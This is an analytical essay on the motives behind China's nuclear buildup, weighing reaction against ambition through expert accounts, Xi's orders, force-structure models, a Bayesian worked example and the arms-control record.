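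Even recent evidence that China plans nuclear and conventional operations separately would only suggest that it doesn't intend to threaten or use nuclear weapons first. Its nuclear force could still shield an invasion of Taiwan, because even a force built purely for retaliation makes an American president less willing to escalate, and its crews don't need to coordinate with the invading units. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that many of China's non-nuclear weapons are designed to push the United States to the threshold of using nuclear weapons and then call its bluff. That plan is dangerous if China might lose its deterrent in a first strike, so being confident that it can retaliate makes the plan much safer.

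Cunningham also found in recent interviews that some people in China expect a larger arsenal to make the United States more prudent, without calculating exactly how a nuclear exchange would go. Lee and Lee likewise think Beijing mainly wants a psychological effect. They differ over its purpose, since an American would see avoiding threats to China's deterrent as prudence but might see abandoning Taiwan as submission.

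Ellis goes further, claiming that China almost certainly has purposes beyond defensive deterrence because it is building more than it thought necessary when the United States and Russia had far larger arsenals. The comparison leaves out improvements in American accuracy and surveillance since then. China might need a larger force against 2,000 accurate warheads than it did against 10,000 inaccurate ones. The better evidence that China wants a nuclear shield for using force is that it openly refuses to rule out force against Taiwan, and a secure second strike would plainly be useful if it attacked.

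Such a shield looks defensive to Beijing. Ellis recalls that the United States made nuclear threats against China during the Korean War and in the Taiwan crises of 1954–1955 and 1958, and that Mao wanted the bomb to end China's vulnerability to such threats. Beijing also regards the Taiwan dispute as an unresolved part of its civil war. In this view, an American fleet coming to the island's aid would be the aggressor, and a nuclear force that kept it away would be doing what China always wanted its deterrent to do.

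The same nuclear force looks aggressive from Taipei. Much of Taiwan's protection comes from the possibility of American help, and a Chinese nuclear force that deterred the United States from intervening would remove that protection while leaving China's invasion forces in place.

### Parity and superiority

Zhang writes that many people in Washington see the buildup as a sprint toward parity. In August 2021, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, warned that the buildup was a "strategic breakout" and said he could drive a truck through China's no-first-use policy. A 2023 study from the Center for Global Security Research, at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested that the buildup was part of Xi's strategy for reaching a "dominant position" in the world. The Pentagon's December 2025 report called China's recent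 military buildup "historic" (Noury 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*).

"Breakout" and "historic" are fair descriptions of how fast China has built, but a frightened government can also build fast. The Livermore study goes further by attributing a goal, dominance, to China. Cheng, who worked at the same center when writing the December 2025 paper, concluded more cautiously that China probably does not seek parity as a goal, though nobody can rule it out.

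Lee and Lee expect China to equal the United States in both the quantity and quality of its nuclear weapons by the early to mid-2030s, but their own figures make equality in quantity unlikely. They reproduce a projection of 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2031. To get from there to the present American stockpile of 3,700 by 2035, China would have to add about 675 warheads a year. If they mean only the nearly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed, China would have to add about 200 a year and deploy its whole stockpile. Reaching 1,000 by 2030 requires adding fewer than 100 a year, and China was well below that pace in 2025.

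Equality in quality is more plausible, and Cheng thinks Chinese authors tend to understand parity this way. China has often tried to master a technology, such as the neutron bomb, to avoid falling behind, without necessarily deploying it. The Chinese arms control expert Li Bin similarly holds that China wants to close the technological gap with the United States and has never sought equal numbers.

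The evidence that China is not seeking numerical parity comes mainly from Chinese writing. CNA's survey found no Chinese author who advocated parity. Many Chinese authors present the Soviet Union's arms race with the United States as a trap to avoid. Even Hu Xijin, the editor who had called for 1,000 warheads, later described the idea of China matching Russia's arsenal as "incredible". Yang Chengjun, a retired researcher from the missile force, complained about people hyping nuclear issues online and warned that a larger arsenal would set off an arms race and support American talk of a Chinese threat.

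These writers probably did not decide how much to build. Many of China's nuclear experts did not expect the silo fields, so they might not expect a decision to seek parity either. Cheng acknowledges that the leaders will decide, and that Chinese authors who deny any interest in parity also set no upper limit on the arsenal. China is expanding its capacity to produce material for warheads and its stockpile is growing, which are two of the signs Cheng looked for. Any explanation of the buildup would predict both, so they are weak evidence that China is seeking parity.

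Lee and Lee also think China's long refusal to join arms control agreements should have warned Americans that it wanted more than a minimal deterrent. China has said such agreements would lock in American advantages, and has described transparency as a tool the strong use against the weak. But it took this position when its force was small and relied on hiding to survive, which gave it an obvious reason not to reveal what it had. The refusal will be better evidence of ambition if it continues after China has a force that doesn't need to be hidden to survive.

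Even if China stopped well short of parity, an American nuclear force sized to deter Russia may look too small to deter both countries. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which Ford quotes, forecast that by the 2030s the United States would, for the first time in its history, face two major nuclear powers as potential adversaries. Washington could therefore decide to build more nuclear weapons because of China's arsenal without concluding anything about China's motives.

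### Could China strike first?

Superiority would be most dangerous if it let China disarm the United States in a surprise attack, but China's projected force is very unlikely to be able to do that. According to the projection that Lee and Lee reproduce, 600 to 700 Chinese warheads could reach the continental United States in 2031. The United States keeps about 400 long-range missiles in silos. Suppose China fired 650 warheads at them and kept none in reserve. It could aim two at each of 250 silos and one at each of the other 150. If each warhead had an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the made-up figure used earlier for an American attack on China's silos, about 40 American missiles would survive. With 800 warheads, enough for two at every silo, about 16 would survive.

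China would also have to deal with American submarines, which missiles aimed at silos would not destroy. The United States keeps several at sea, where China has no good way to find them, and one submarine carrying 20 missiles with four warheads each would have 80 warheads.

Even the result for the silos overstates what China could destroy. The United States can launch its missiles before incoming warheads land, so many of the silos might be empty by then. The calculation also assumes that China's warheads are accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, but Ellis describes the old DF-5s as too imprecise for that, even with several warheads each. The glider China tested in 2021 could in principle approach over the South Pole and avoid American warning radars, but Ellis reports that it missed its target by 24 miles.

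Even with more warheads and better accuracy, China would still need a way to find American submarines to carry out a first strike. A large program to track them across the open ocean would therefore be much stronger evidence that China plans such a strike than another field of silos would be.

### Distrust without alarm

Someone can distrust China's aims without being very alarmed by its nuclear buildup. Goldstein, for example, suspects China's aims toward Taiwan but dismisses talk of a Chinese first strike. Lee and Lee are more worried, but they focus largely on having American allies rearm with conventional weapons, backed by a credible American nuclear guarantee. They call the idea of allies building their own nuclear weapons a distraction.

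If China wants its nuclear arsenal as a shield for using conventional force, how alarming that is depends on what the United States would have done without the shield. If no president was ever likely to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, China gains little by making that threat less believable, and ships, aircraft and conventional missiles would matter far more to Taiwan's future. If the United States was counting on the threat to make up for weaker conventional forces near China, the new missiles undermine a threat it needed. They might also persuade a president that even a conventional war with China was too dangerous to fight, which would matter more to Taiwan than any change in the number of warheads.

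## How do regime insecurity and Xi Jinping's rule complicate the choice?

Zhao doubts that American weapons are the main reason for the buildup. He thinks much of it comes from the Chinese government's fear of losing power, which a government can feel even when no foreign army threatens its country. In his account, Xi Jinping expects the United States to become more hostile to China's political system as China catches up, and believes that visible strength will make Washington accept that system and coexist with it. Xi has therefore ordered more nuclear weapons as a political counterweight, without tying them to a precise military requirement.

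Zhao published an early version of this argument through the Carnegie Endowment (2021), soon after outsiders found the silos. Experts had already worried about American weapons for decades, but the leaders had apparently put off a large buildup because they had other priorities and saw no immediate threat from abroad, and they changed their minds under Xi. If that is right, the leaders' politics explain the buildup more than the experts' calculations do.

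### Political stability and nuclear stability

Western specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither of two nuclear powers has much reason to race for more weapons or to strike first in a crisis. Chinese leaders use the term for the health of their whole relationship with the United States. They want Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, live peacefully with it and respect what Beijing calls its core interests. Zhao calls the first meaning nuclear stability and the second political stability.

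The two governments therefore want to talk about different things. American officials want to manage nuclear risks however bad relations become, but senior Chinese officials have increasingly hinted that Washington must settle the political dispute first. After Joe Biden and Xi met by video in November 2021, Biden's national security adviser said the two leaders had agreed to look into discussing strategic stability. Almost three years later, official talks had made little progress.

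The Chinese military calls the political role of its missiles "strategic counterbalance". The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* says that strategic deterrence can sometimes "directly achieve political goals". Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, described a 2012 meeting at which Xi spoke of the role of nuclear weapons in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. Xi also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first while its economy declined.

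Senior Chinese officials have never explained how a larger nuclear arsenal would reduce American political and economic pressure on China. It may well make an American president more careful about fighting China, but it is harder to see why it would stop Washington from restricting exports or criticizing repression in Xinjiang. During the Cold War, nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers but not the proxy wars, sanctions and political pressure that, in Zhao's view, hastened the Soviet collapse. Beijing could try to link military and political disputes, for example by raising tension around Taiwan until Washington cut back official visits to the island.

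The goal of making Congress respect the Communist Party is so vague that nobody can calculate how many warheads it would take, which also makes it hard to know when to stop building them. By contrast, a planner who wants ten warheads to reach the United States after a first strike can at least estimate how many China needs.

### Xi's orders

Zhao reconstructs the decisions mainly from party documents and Xi's instructions to the armed forces. The last entry comes from Zhao's later Foreign Affairs essay, *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026).

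| Date | Instruction or decision |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Xi tells the missile force to become a "powerful informatized strategic missile force" |
| December 2015 | Xi makes it a full military service, the Rocket Force, and tells it to improve its "strategic counterbalance capabilities" |
| 2016 | Xi visits its headquarters and tells it to "expedite the pace of development" |
| 2018 | Xi tells navy officials that China's sea-based nuclear forces must "massively develop" |
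| Autumn 2020 | The party's proposal for the next five-year plan calls for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems |
| March 2021 | Xi tells military delegates to "accelerate" this work |
| October 2022 | Xi announces the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" |
| March 2026 | Beijing says it will "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrence capabilities |

At first, Xi was acting on his expectation that the United States would resist giving up its dominance. When he took power, Beijing was already uneasy about Barack Obama's turn toward Asia. Xi's predecessors had wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force and had rarely called for a powerful one. Zhao thinks China was considering important changes by 2014, and that the 2016 visit was probably a milestone in the decision to expand.

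By 2020 the expectation had turned into alarm. The Trump administration attacked China's political system during the pandemic, and Beijing suspected it of wanting regime change. China's Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that year that the country faced its worst international environment since 1989, when the government had feared for its survival during the Tiananmen Square protests. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao links these fears to China's clearest commitment to a faster buildup, which came soon afterward.

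Xi had also helped create the hostility he predicted. Western governments were alarmed by his concentration of power, the repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and the military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea. Their criticism then confirmed his belief that they wanted to hold China back.

The March 2021 instruction is better evidence about the pace of the buildup than about its origins. Newspapers reported the first silo field at the end of June 2021, less than four months later, and China must have planned the site well before that. The fears of 2020 may have sped up the work, but the original plan probably reflected Xi's more general expectation of trouble. Zhao places the first decision early in Xi's rule, which is consistent with this explanation.

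Zhao also sees a political reason for choosing silos. China can build them faster than submarines or bombers, so they suited a leader who wanted to show more strength soon, even though mobile missiles are harder to destroy. Mao faced a similar choice in 1964. Waiting to test until China was closer to having usable weapons would have left its enemies less time to attack the program once they knew about it. Mao tested early because he thought the bomb's main use was to "scare people".

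Beijing's denial of a major expansion seems odd if the silos were meant to impress Washington. Zhao argues that Beijing wanted to deflect pressure and buy time, and was confident that American intelligence would notice the buildup anyway. That is plausible, because hundreds of silos in open desert are hard to miss. But Beijing would have expected the Americans to notice even if it had built the silos only to survive an attack.

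### One leader and fewer advisers

The missile force once had little influence. NDU Press (2019) reports that for several decades the defense research bureaucracy dominated decisions about nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Leading weapons scientists had direct access to the country's leaders, and many later favored restraint and arms control, partly because they had met their Western counterparts.

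Deng Xiaoping also held the military back, telling it in 1985 to be patient. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), Deng and like-minded officials ended work on two kinds of tactical warhead and did not even fund the DF-5 missile well enough to ensure it could reliably reach the United States.

Xi lifted these limits. He tends to give general directions and let officers work out the details, and officers who want to prove their loyalty are more likely to exceed his wishes than to fall short of them. Much of what they ask for predates Xi's rule. Since the 1980s the military has shown little resistance to Western ideas such as the triad and rapid launch. Some of the weapons it has acquired make retaliation more certain, others suit a limited nuclear war near Taiwan, and others mainly display power. This would help explain the bombers and additional DF-5s, which the reaction argument explains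 poorly. Several parts of the military have shaped the arsenal, so it need not have a single purpose.

Civilian experts have lost influence over the same period. Around 2016 some of them debated whether China should expand its nuclear forces, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger arsenal made the debate irrelevant. Some senior civilians later doubted that investing heavily in silos was wise, especially if each missile carried several warheads. According to Zhao, the military's view prevailed and the doubters went quiet.

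*The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus 2025) describes a similar decline. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, a community of engineers, physicists and academics debated nuclear strategy and helped lead China to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. That community has been shrinking since 2012, partly because of retirements and pandemic travel restrictions and partly for political reasons. Universities now have more party committees, and scholars face closer scrutiny of what they say and write.

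Leveringhaus warns against assuming that a younger, more political generation will favor larger forces or oppose arms control. Leveringhaus also cites Zhao for several points, including the experts' surprise at the silos, so their agreement is only partly independent.

According to Leveringhaus, the party celebrates "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era effort that produced China's first atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite, and invokes its "spirit" to motivate people working on projects from high-speed rail to space. Zhao describes how this affects the weapons establishment. Many children of the first nuclear scientists joined the same remote institutes, and the state holds up its weapons scientists as models of patriotism. People whose families have devoted their lives to this work are unlikely to ask whether China has enough warheads. The public has essentially no say, so there is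 little reason to think that Xi chose the silos to satisfy popular demand.

The purges have made dissent even riskier. In 2023 Xi removed the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and Li's deputies. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the crackdown at first targeted corruption, including in the Rocket Force's procurement, but has become increasingly political. It has since reached the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. On August 28, 2026, China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the commission, leaving only two of its seven members active, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). *China’s Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) reports that Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, had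 joined the Politburo by November.

Under Chinese rules, the commission and the party's top leaders decide together on any use of nuclear weapons, so very few senior officers would now share that decision with Xi. Tian Shichen, a former defense ministry official, rejects the idea that Xi has concentrated personal power. He told The Straits Times that the party has always had absolute leadership over the military.

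In the Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao argues that frightened generals are less willing to support anything politically risky, such as arms control talks. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. The purges might also slow the buildup, because they have removed experienced commanders and disrupted the arms industry. The Pentagon did report slower warhead production through 2024, though the slowdown may have had other causes. A powerful leader also doesn't guarantee good work. Zhao suggests that the faulty silo lids may reflect pressure to meet tight deadlines as well as corruption.

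### Is fear for the regime a security motive?

A party that wants to stay in power seems to fit Glaser's definition of a security seeker, which wants to keep what it has. But keeping the party in power is different from keeping the country safe. Chinese leaders see threats to the party's rule in foreign criticism, export controls and even feminism, which some suspect Western governments of promoting to cause unrest. They would feel safe from all of these only if other countries changed a great deal.

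The official list of core interests has the same problem. It once covered only sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, but since 2011 it has also included China's political system, its social stability and the conditions for its economic development. Preserving the political system is a defensive aim, while "national reunification", also on the list, would change the status quo by bringing Taiwan under Beijing's control. An American promise to respect China's core interests would therefore both reassure a nervous government and satisfy an expansionist one.

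Zhao calls insecurity and ambition "two sides of the same coin". Chinese leaders think only material power can protect them, so they believe they must weaken American dominance. Zhao cites the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston on how fear can produce such aims. A state that is sure of its own innocence assumes its rival knows it is harmless, so it takes the rival's weapons as proof of aggression. Dean Acheson reasoned this way about Moscow in 1949. If the fear becomes strong enough, Johnston argues, the state may come to believe it can be safe only by destroying its rival. A state that wants only to protect itself is then as dangerous to others as a greedy one.

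This account fits much of what Beijing says and does, but it is hard to refute. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Beijing sees the American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 as a reminder that Washington still topples authoritarian governments, and Washington's greater caution over Taiwan since Donald Trump returned to office as proof that China's strength is working. Both give it a reason to keep building. Leaders may think this way, but if they do, outsiders can learn little from the continued buildup alone about whether Zhao is right.

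### Would American restraint help?

If Zhao is right, the limits on American missile defenses and counterforce weapons that are central to Hui Zhang's account would ease only part of Beijing's fear. Even if a president canceled Golden Dome, American officials and newspapers would still criticize one-party rule.

Political reassurance is much harder to provide than a limit on interceptors. Beijing has not spelled out what it wants, and no president can bind Congress or later presidents. American officials may also think the fear comes from China's own repression and censorship, and so feel little obligation to relieve it.

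Zhao nevertheless thinks American choices matter. He believes China's leaders are probably deciding the arsenal's size step by step and have not committed to parity. The military still has to turn a political order into specific weapons, and it may ask for many more if it thinks the United States is gaining an advantage in fighting a nuclear war. In the Foreign Affairs essay, he suggests that Washington limit its nuclear deployments in the Asia-Pacific in exchange for limits on China's shorter-range systems.

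Some steps might address both kinds of fear. In *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, Zhao (2022) recommended talks about each country's vulnerability to the other's nuclear retaliation. Chinese experts have long wanted Washington to acknowledge this vulnerability. Leveringhaus thinks the idea has strong political value for China as well as military value. By acknowledging it, Washington would signal to Chinese planners that it did not expect to disarm them, and to Xi that it was dealing with China more as an equal. The acknowledgment would not settle whether the United States accepts Communist Party rule, and Beijing might again conclude that it had won the concession with its missiles.

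### How good is the evidence?

Outsiders have no record of the meetings at which Xi and his generals chose the size of the nuclear force. Zhao relies on public instructions, secondhand reports of closed speeches and private conversations with Chinese experts. The conversations are good evidence that the experts felt excluded and confused, but weaker evidence of Xi's motives, because most of the experts did not attend those meetings.

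Such evidence can be uncertain. At a conference in 2019, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said confidently that launching on warning would be incompatible with no first use. Zhao infers that Fu did not know the military was already pursuing a launch-on-warning capability. Zhao may be right, but Fu may also have known and been defending the official line, as diplomats often do.

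Slogans are easier to verify but harder to interpret. Minnie Chan of the *South China Morning Post* reported on a commentary in the military's newspaper that called for a stronger nuclear deterrent. A single sentence in the commentary cited strategic counterbalance, great-power status and national security as reasons, so a reader could quote it to support almost any explanation of the buildup.

Since about 2017 the Rocket Force has talked much more about fighting and winning wars, and it now says the DF-41 can help achieve "strategic decisive victory". Zhao thinks the force may simply be repeating Xi's general demand for combat readiness to show its loyalty, and that it would be premature to infer a new doctrine. The same caution should apply to "strategic counterbalance", the slogan on which much of his own account depends. That slogan is stronger evidence because Xi used it himself and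 the government wrote it into the Rocket Force's mission in 2019, but it doesn't establish whether Xi also had a military requirement in mind.

### A new policy or an old one?

Zhang sees far more continuity and attributes the buildup to a change of main adversary. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Zhang thinks the present leaders still follow the same basic strategy against a more capable enemy.

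Zhao thinks poverty explains China's old restraint better than principle does. Mao saw no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", but China is no longer poor. Zhao also argues that Chinese institutions tend to rationalize major shifts afterward, which makes policy look more continuous than it was. If so, Chinese sources written after a decision may overstate the continuity that Zhang finds in them.

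The history of the 1980s gives some support to each explanation. Deng canceled weapons that China was able to develop, so poverty cannot explain all of its restraint. But if China's leaders always wanted a reliable second strike, as Zhang thinks, it is odd that they settled for a force as vulnerable as the one in Wu's model. Xi seems to want much more certainty. China may have needed missiles that could reach the United States because its adversary had changed, and the change of leader may help explain why it wanted so many.

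## Can the evidence tell reaction from ambition?

Zhang and Zhao both use Chinese sources but reach different conclusions about the buildup, so more quotations from Chinese leaders may not settle the argument. Analysts can also compare what each explanation predicts with what China has built and done. *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) does this for six explanations. Logan and Saunders are the two American specialists who thought in 2021 that China was unlikely to adopt tactical nuclear weapons.

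### Six models and the same silos

Logan and Saunders call their explanations models. For each model, the table gives China's hypothesized aim and how much support they found. The third column, on what to look for, is inferred from their definitions.

| Model | China's aim | What one would expect to find | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Keep its ability to retaliate as US capabilities improve | Missiles that survive or launch quickly, ways through defenses, changes that follow US programs | Strong |
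| Nuclear shield | Also deter limited nuclear strikes and conventional intervention, especially over Taiwan | The same forces, plus regional nuclear weapons and plans that link them to conventional war | Strong |
| Great-power status | Have a force like those of the United States and Russia | A visible triad and technology that matches theirs, whether or not it helps the force survive | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single aim; the arsenal results from bargaining among services, scientists and officials | Weapons that suit particular organizations and overlap with one another | Weak |
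| Theater deterrence | Be able to carry out nuclear strikes on a battlefield | Precise, low-yield weapons and units that train to use them | Least |
| Nuclear superiority | Dominate other nuclear states, in Asia or worldwide | Larger numbers than rivals, accurate warheads, defenses, ways to hunt submarines | Least |

For each model, Logan and Saunders worked out the kind of nuclear force it would most likely produce. They also looked for other signs, including how closely China's program followed US policy, the nuclear infrastructure China was building, its doctrine and public signals, and how it made decisions. They then compared the predictions with China's force as it stood and with a projection for 2031.

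The two comparisons gave different results, as Logan explained in CACR's *David Logan on His Newest Publication on China's Nuclear Buildup* (2023), an interview with a Washington research center. China's force in 2023 still looked largely like one built for retaliation, as expected after decades in which retaliation was clearly the strategy. The force projected for 2031 was much more ambiguous, and several models that explained the 2023 force badly became far more credible.

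Part of the evidence for the more ambitious models is therefore a forecast. Some of the estimates for 2031 come from US government reports, and the Pentagon's past projections of Chinese warheads have sometimes been too low and may at other times have been too high. If the 2031 force turns out smaller or simpler than expected, it will look more like China's old retaliatory force, and the case for the more ambitious models will be weaker.

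The ratings also measure each model's fit separately, so a strong rating for one doesn't count against another. Logan and Saunders describe the nuclear shield as a stronger version of the secure second strike. The shield is meant, in Saunders's words, to "make the world safe for conventional aggression", but it starts with the same survivable missiles that a purely retaliatory force needs.

The silo fields fit every model except theater deterrence, which gives China little reason to build silos for intercontinental missiles. Whether China fears a disarming strike or wants a shield for a war over Taiwan, it needs missiles that can survive an attack or launch before it lands. If China wants status, silos give it a large force that foreigners can see. If it wants superiority, it needs somewhere to put hundreds of additional warheads. Bargaining inside the military could also have produced the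 silos, since Rocket Force engineers had recommended building more.

Low-yield weapons would distinguish between the models better. Logan and Saunders think that deploying them would mark a significant shift in how China views the usefulness of nuclear weapons. Logan said in 2023 that, as far as outsiders could tell, the smallest warheads China had deployed had yields of 200 to 300 kilotons, more than a dozen times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Warheads that large are badly suited to a limited strike, so their size, unlike the silos, is evidence against theater deterrence.

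Logan was also a little surprised by Beijing's silence. China has always been secretive about its nuclear hardware, but it used to be more open about what the weapons were for. As of 2023, it had not explained the new ones or even acknowledged an expansion. The 2025 white paper gives only a partial explanation.

The weak rating for bureaucratic politics seems to conflict with Zhao's account, in which officers translated Xi's general orders into weapons they had wanted for years. But China's military is secretive, so outsiders would find little evidence of internal bargaining even if it mattered a great deal.

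### Ambition that grows with power

In Logan and Saunders's study, China can have several motives at once. In *The Strategic Intent behind China's Nuclear Buildup*, a paper for a Harvard program on US-Japan relations, Kakihara (2026) instead proposes that China has one strategy, which passes through three phases as the country's relative power grows. The idea comes from Sun Tzu, who advised generals to suit their conduct to the balance of forces, and from Mao's theory of protracted war, which moves from defense through stalemate to counteroffensive.

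In the first phase, China is weak and keeps only a small force for retaliation. In the second, it confronts a rival of similar strength, seeks parity, and builds a shield that makes American intervention in a regional war more dangerous. In the third, still in the future, China has or believes it has an advantage and uses nuclear weapons more actively for coercion. Kakihara places China in the second phase, citing the silos, the triad, the weapons designed to get through missile defenses, and signs of higher readiness.

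This model explains better than the reaction argument why China put up with a vulnerable force for so long. China was too weak to do otherwise, and its pledge of no first use suited a weak state. But a frightened state would also want all four of the changes that Kakihara cites. Kakihara accepts that fear of American capabilities powerfully explains the timing and direction of China's modernization, and objects mainly that this explanation leaves out coercion and politics.

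Kakihara also judges that the silos far exceed what a minimal second strike requires. Whether they do depends on the attack China expects. In the earlier example, an American strike with two warheads per silo left about 13 of 320 missiles. A planner who feared that strike and did not trust launch on warning might not find 320 silos excessive.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Kakihara cites Logan and Saunders as finding good support for both nuclear shielding and "theater control", but theater deterrence, their closest model to theater control, was one of the two with the least support. Kakihara also repeats the Pentagon's doubtful projection of 1,500 warheads by the mid-2030s.

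A larger difficulty is that the phases have no clear boundaries. China could be in the second phase whether it stops at 1,000 warheads or goes on to 2,000, though 2,000 could also mean it is moving toward the third. The model does predict that a China that kept getting stronger would not accept a lasting limit far below the United States, so its behavior in arms control talks would be a better test of the model than its construction sites.

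### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds between two explanations. Call them reaction and ambition. The rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of two likelihoods:

new odds of reaction = old odds × (probability of the observation if reaction is true ÷ probability of the observation if ambition is true)

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds between reaction and ambition. China expanded its force suddenly once it had become rich, after decades with a vulnerable one. The analyst gives this a likelihood of 0.6 under reaction and 0.8 under ambition, so the odds of reaction become 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43 percent. China also put its silos out of reach of American conventional missiles, and the analyst gives this a likelihood of 0.8 under reaction and 0.5 under ambition. The odds become 0.75 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 1.2 to 1, and the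 probability of reaction rises to 55 percent.

These likelihoods are made up, but the example shows how little two fairly suggestive facts should change someone's view when they point in opposite directions. An observation that both explanations predict equally well should not change it at all, so if the analyst thinks 320 new silos were equally likely under either, the odds should stay the same, however alarming the silos look in photographs.

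The calculation goes wrong if the analyst counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the analyst gives China's warning satellites and its practice of rapid launches the same likelihoods as the location of the silos. Multiplying the likelihoods for all three raises the probability of reaction to 75 percent. But all three may follow from a single decision to protect China's land-based missiles from attack. If the other two were almost certain to follow from that decision, whatever its motive, they add almost nothing and the probability should stay at about 55 percent. The same problem arises when several authors rely on one Pentagon estimate or on the same conversations with Chinese experts.

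Vague hypotheses cause a different kind of error. "Ambition" could mean that China wants status or that it wants a nuclear shield. A shield requires silos that can survive, whereas a China seeking status has little reason to care whether its silos are within range of conventional missiles. The table repeats the example with ambition split in two. The likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, so the figures for reaction don't change.

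| | Reaction | Status | Nuclear shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of sudden expansion | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability afterward | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Likelihood of silos placed out of range | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability afterward | 55% | 9% | 36% |

The second observation raised the probability of reaction from 43 to 55 percent and the probability of a nuclear shield from 29 to 36 percent. Only the probability of status, the less dangerous form of ambition, fell. An official who mainly worries about Taiwan would therefore be wrong to find the higher probability of reaction reassuring.

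China may also be acting from both fear and ambition. If an analyst adds this mixed explanation, assigns it a likelihood of 0.8 for each observation, and starts all three explanations at one third, the mixed one ends at 42 percent, ahead of reaction at 32 and ambition at 26. This lead is partly justified, since a state with two motives has more reasons to do what China has done. But it can also be misleading if the analyst assigns the likelihoods after seeing the result. If sudden expansion had a probability of 0.8 under the mixed explanation, its absence had a probability of at most 0.2, yet an analyst who already knows what happened can easily believe that the explanation would have fitted either result.

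Even careful analysts may disagree on the likelihoods. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) describes how differently China and the United States judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive. Chinese analysts usually ask whether a state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. The United States looks aggressive by those standards because it keeps the option of first use and tries to limit the damage it would suffer. American strategists tend to assume that any nuclear power will use its arsenal for coercion if it can, and they expect Beijing to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war. Each side considers its own actions a response to the other's.

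The same event can drive American and Chinese analysts further apart. When China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific in July 2026, an American analyst might have thought the test twice as likely from an ambitious China as from a frightened one, and a Chinese analyst might have thought the reverse. If both had started from even odds, the American would then put the chance that China was reacting out of fear at 33 percent, and the Chinese analyst would put it at 67 percent. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, more cautiously treats the launch as a reminder that China's motives are still uncertain.

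### What Beijing did when offered talks

Weapons are ambiguous evidence partly because reactive and ambitious states both need them. Diplomacy might reveal more, since a state that only wants safety should be interested in limits that would make it safer. The diplomatic record since 2023 consists mostly of refusals and declarations.

Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing its displeasure at American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In December 2026 the association, an American group that favors arms control, still listed the 2023 meeting as the most recent of its kind.

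Either fear or ambition could have led China to suspend the talks. China's deterrent had long depended on concealment, and American officials were likely to ask about the numbers and locations of its weapons. A fearful China could also have seen US arms for Taiwan as proof of hostility, and talks on managing nuclear risk would then have seemed pointless or even insincere. An ambitious China could keep building without having to explain itself, and could try to get Washington to reduce its help for Taiwan in exchange for resuming talks.

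Beijing's stated reason for suspending the talks slightly favors a motive connected with Taiwan. If its most urgent fear was losing its ability to retaliate, it could have used the talks to press for limits on American missile defenses and precision weapons, but it gave them up over Taiwan. This is weak evidence, because China often suspends military and diplomatic contacts over Taiwan, whatever their subject.

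Also in 2024, China renewed its proposal that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. An ambitious China would have liked such a treaty at least as much as a frightened one, so American reluctance to accept it is weak evidence of China's motives. Those who believe China is afraid can point out that it has long made the promise itself, and a mutual pledge might also have reassured Chinese strategists who worried about a limited American nuclear strike. But China would have given up little. As Logan noted in the CACR interview, the conventional balance near China has shifted in its favor, which makes it less likely to need nuclear weapons first. The United States would have had to renounce a threat that its allies partly rely on.

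New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American concern that the US arsenal was too small now that China was building up. Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States and Russia, which already had far more warheads than China, were now free to add more, while Americans could conclude that China's buildup had made the old limits unsafe. Both conclusions are reasonable, and each gives the side that reaches it a reason to build.

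President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, agree that three-way limits should be the goal. They argue that the end of New START has left the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, and that a treaty between Washington and Moscow alone can't deal with China's rise. They also use the projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads.

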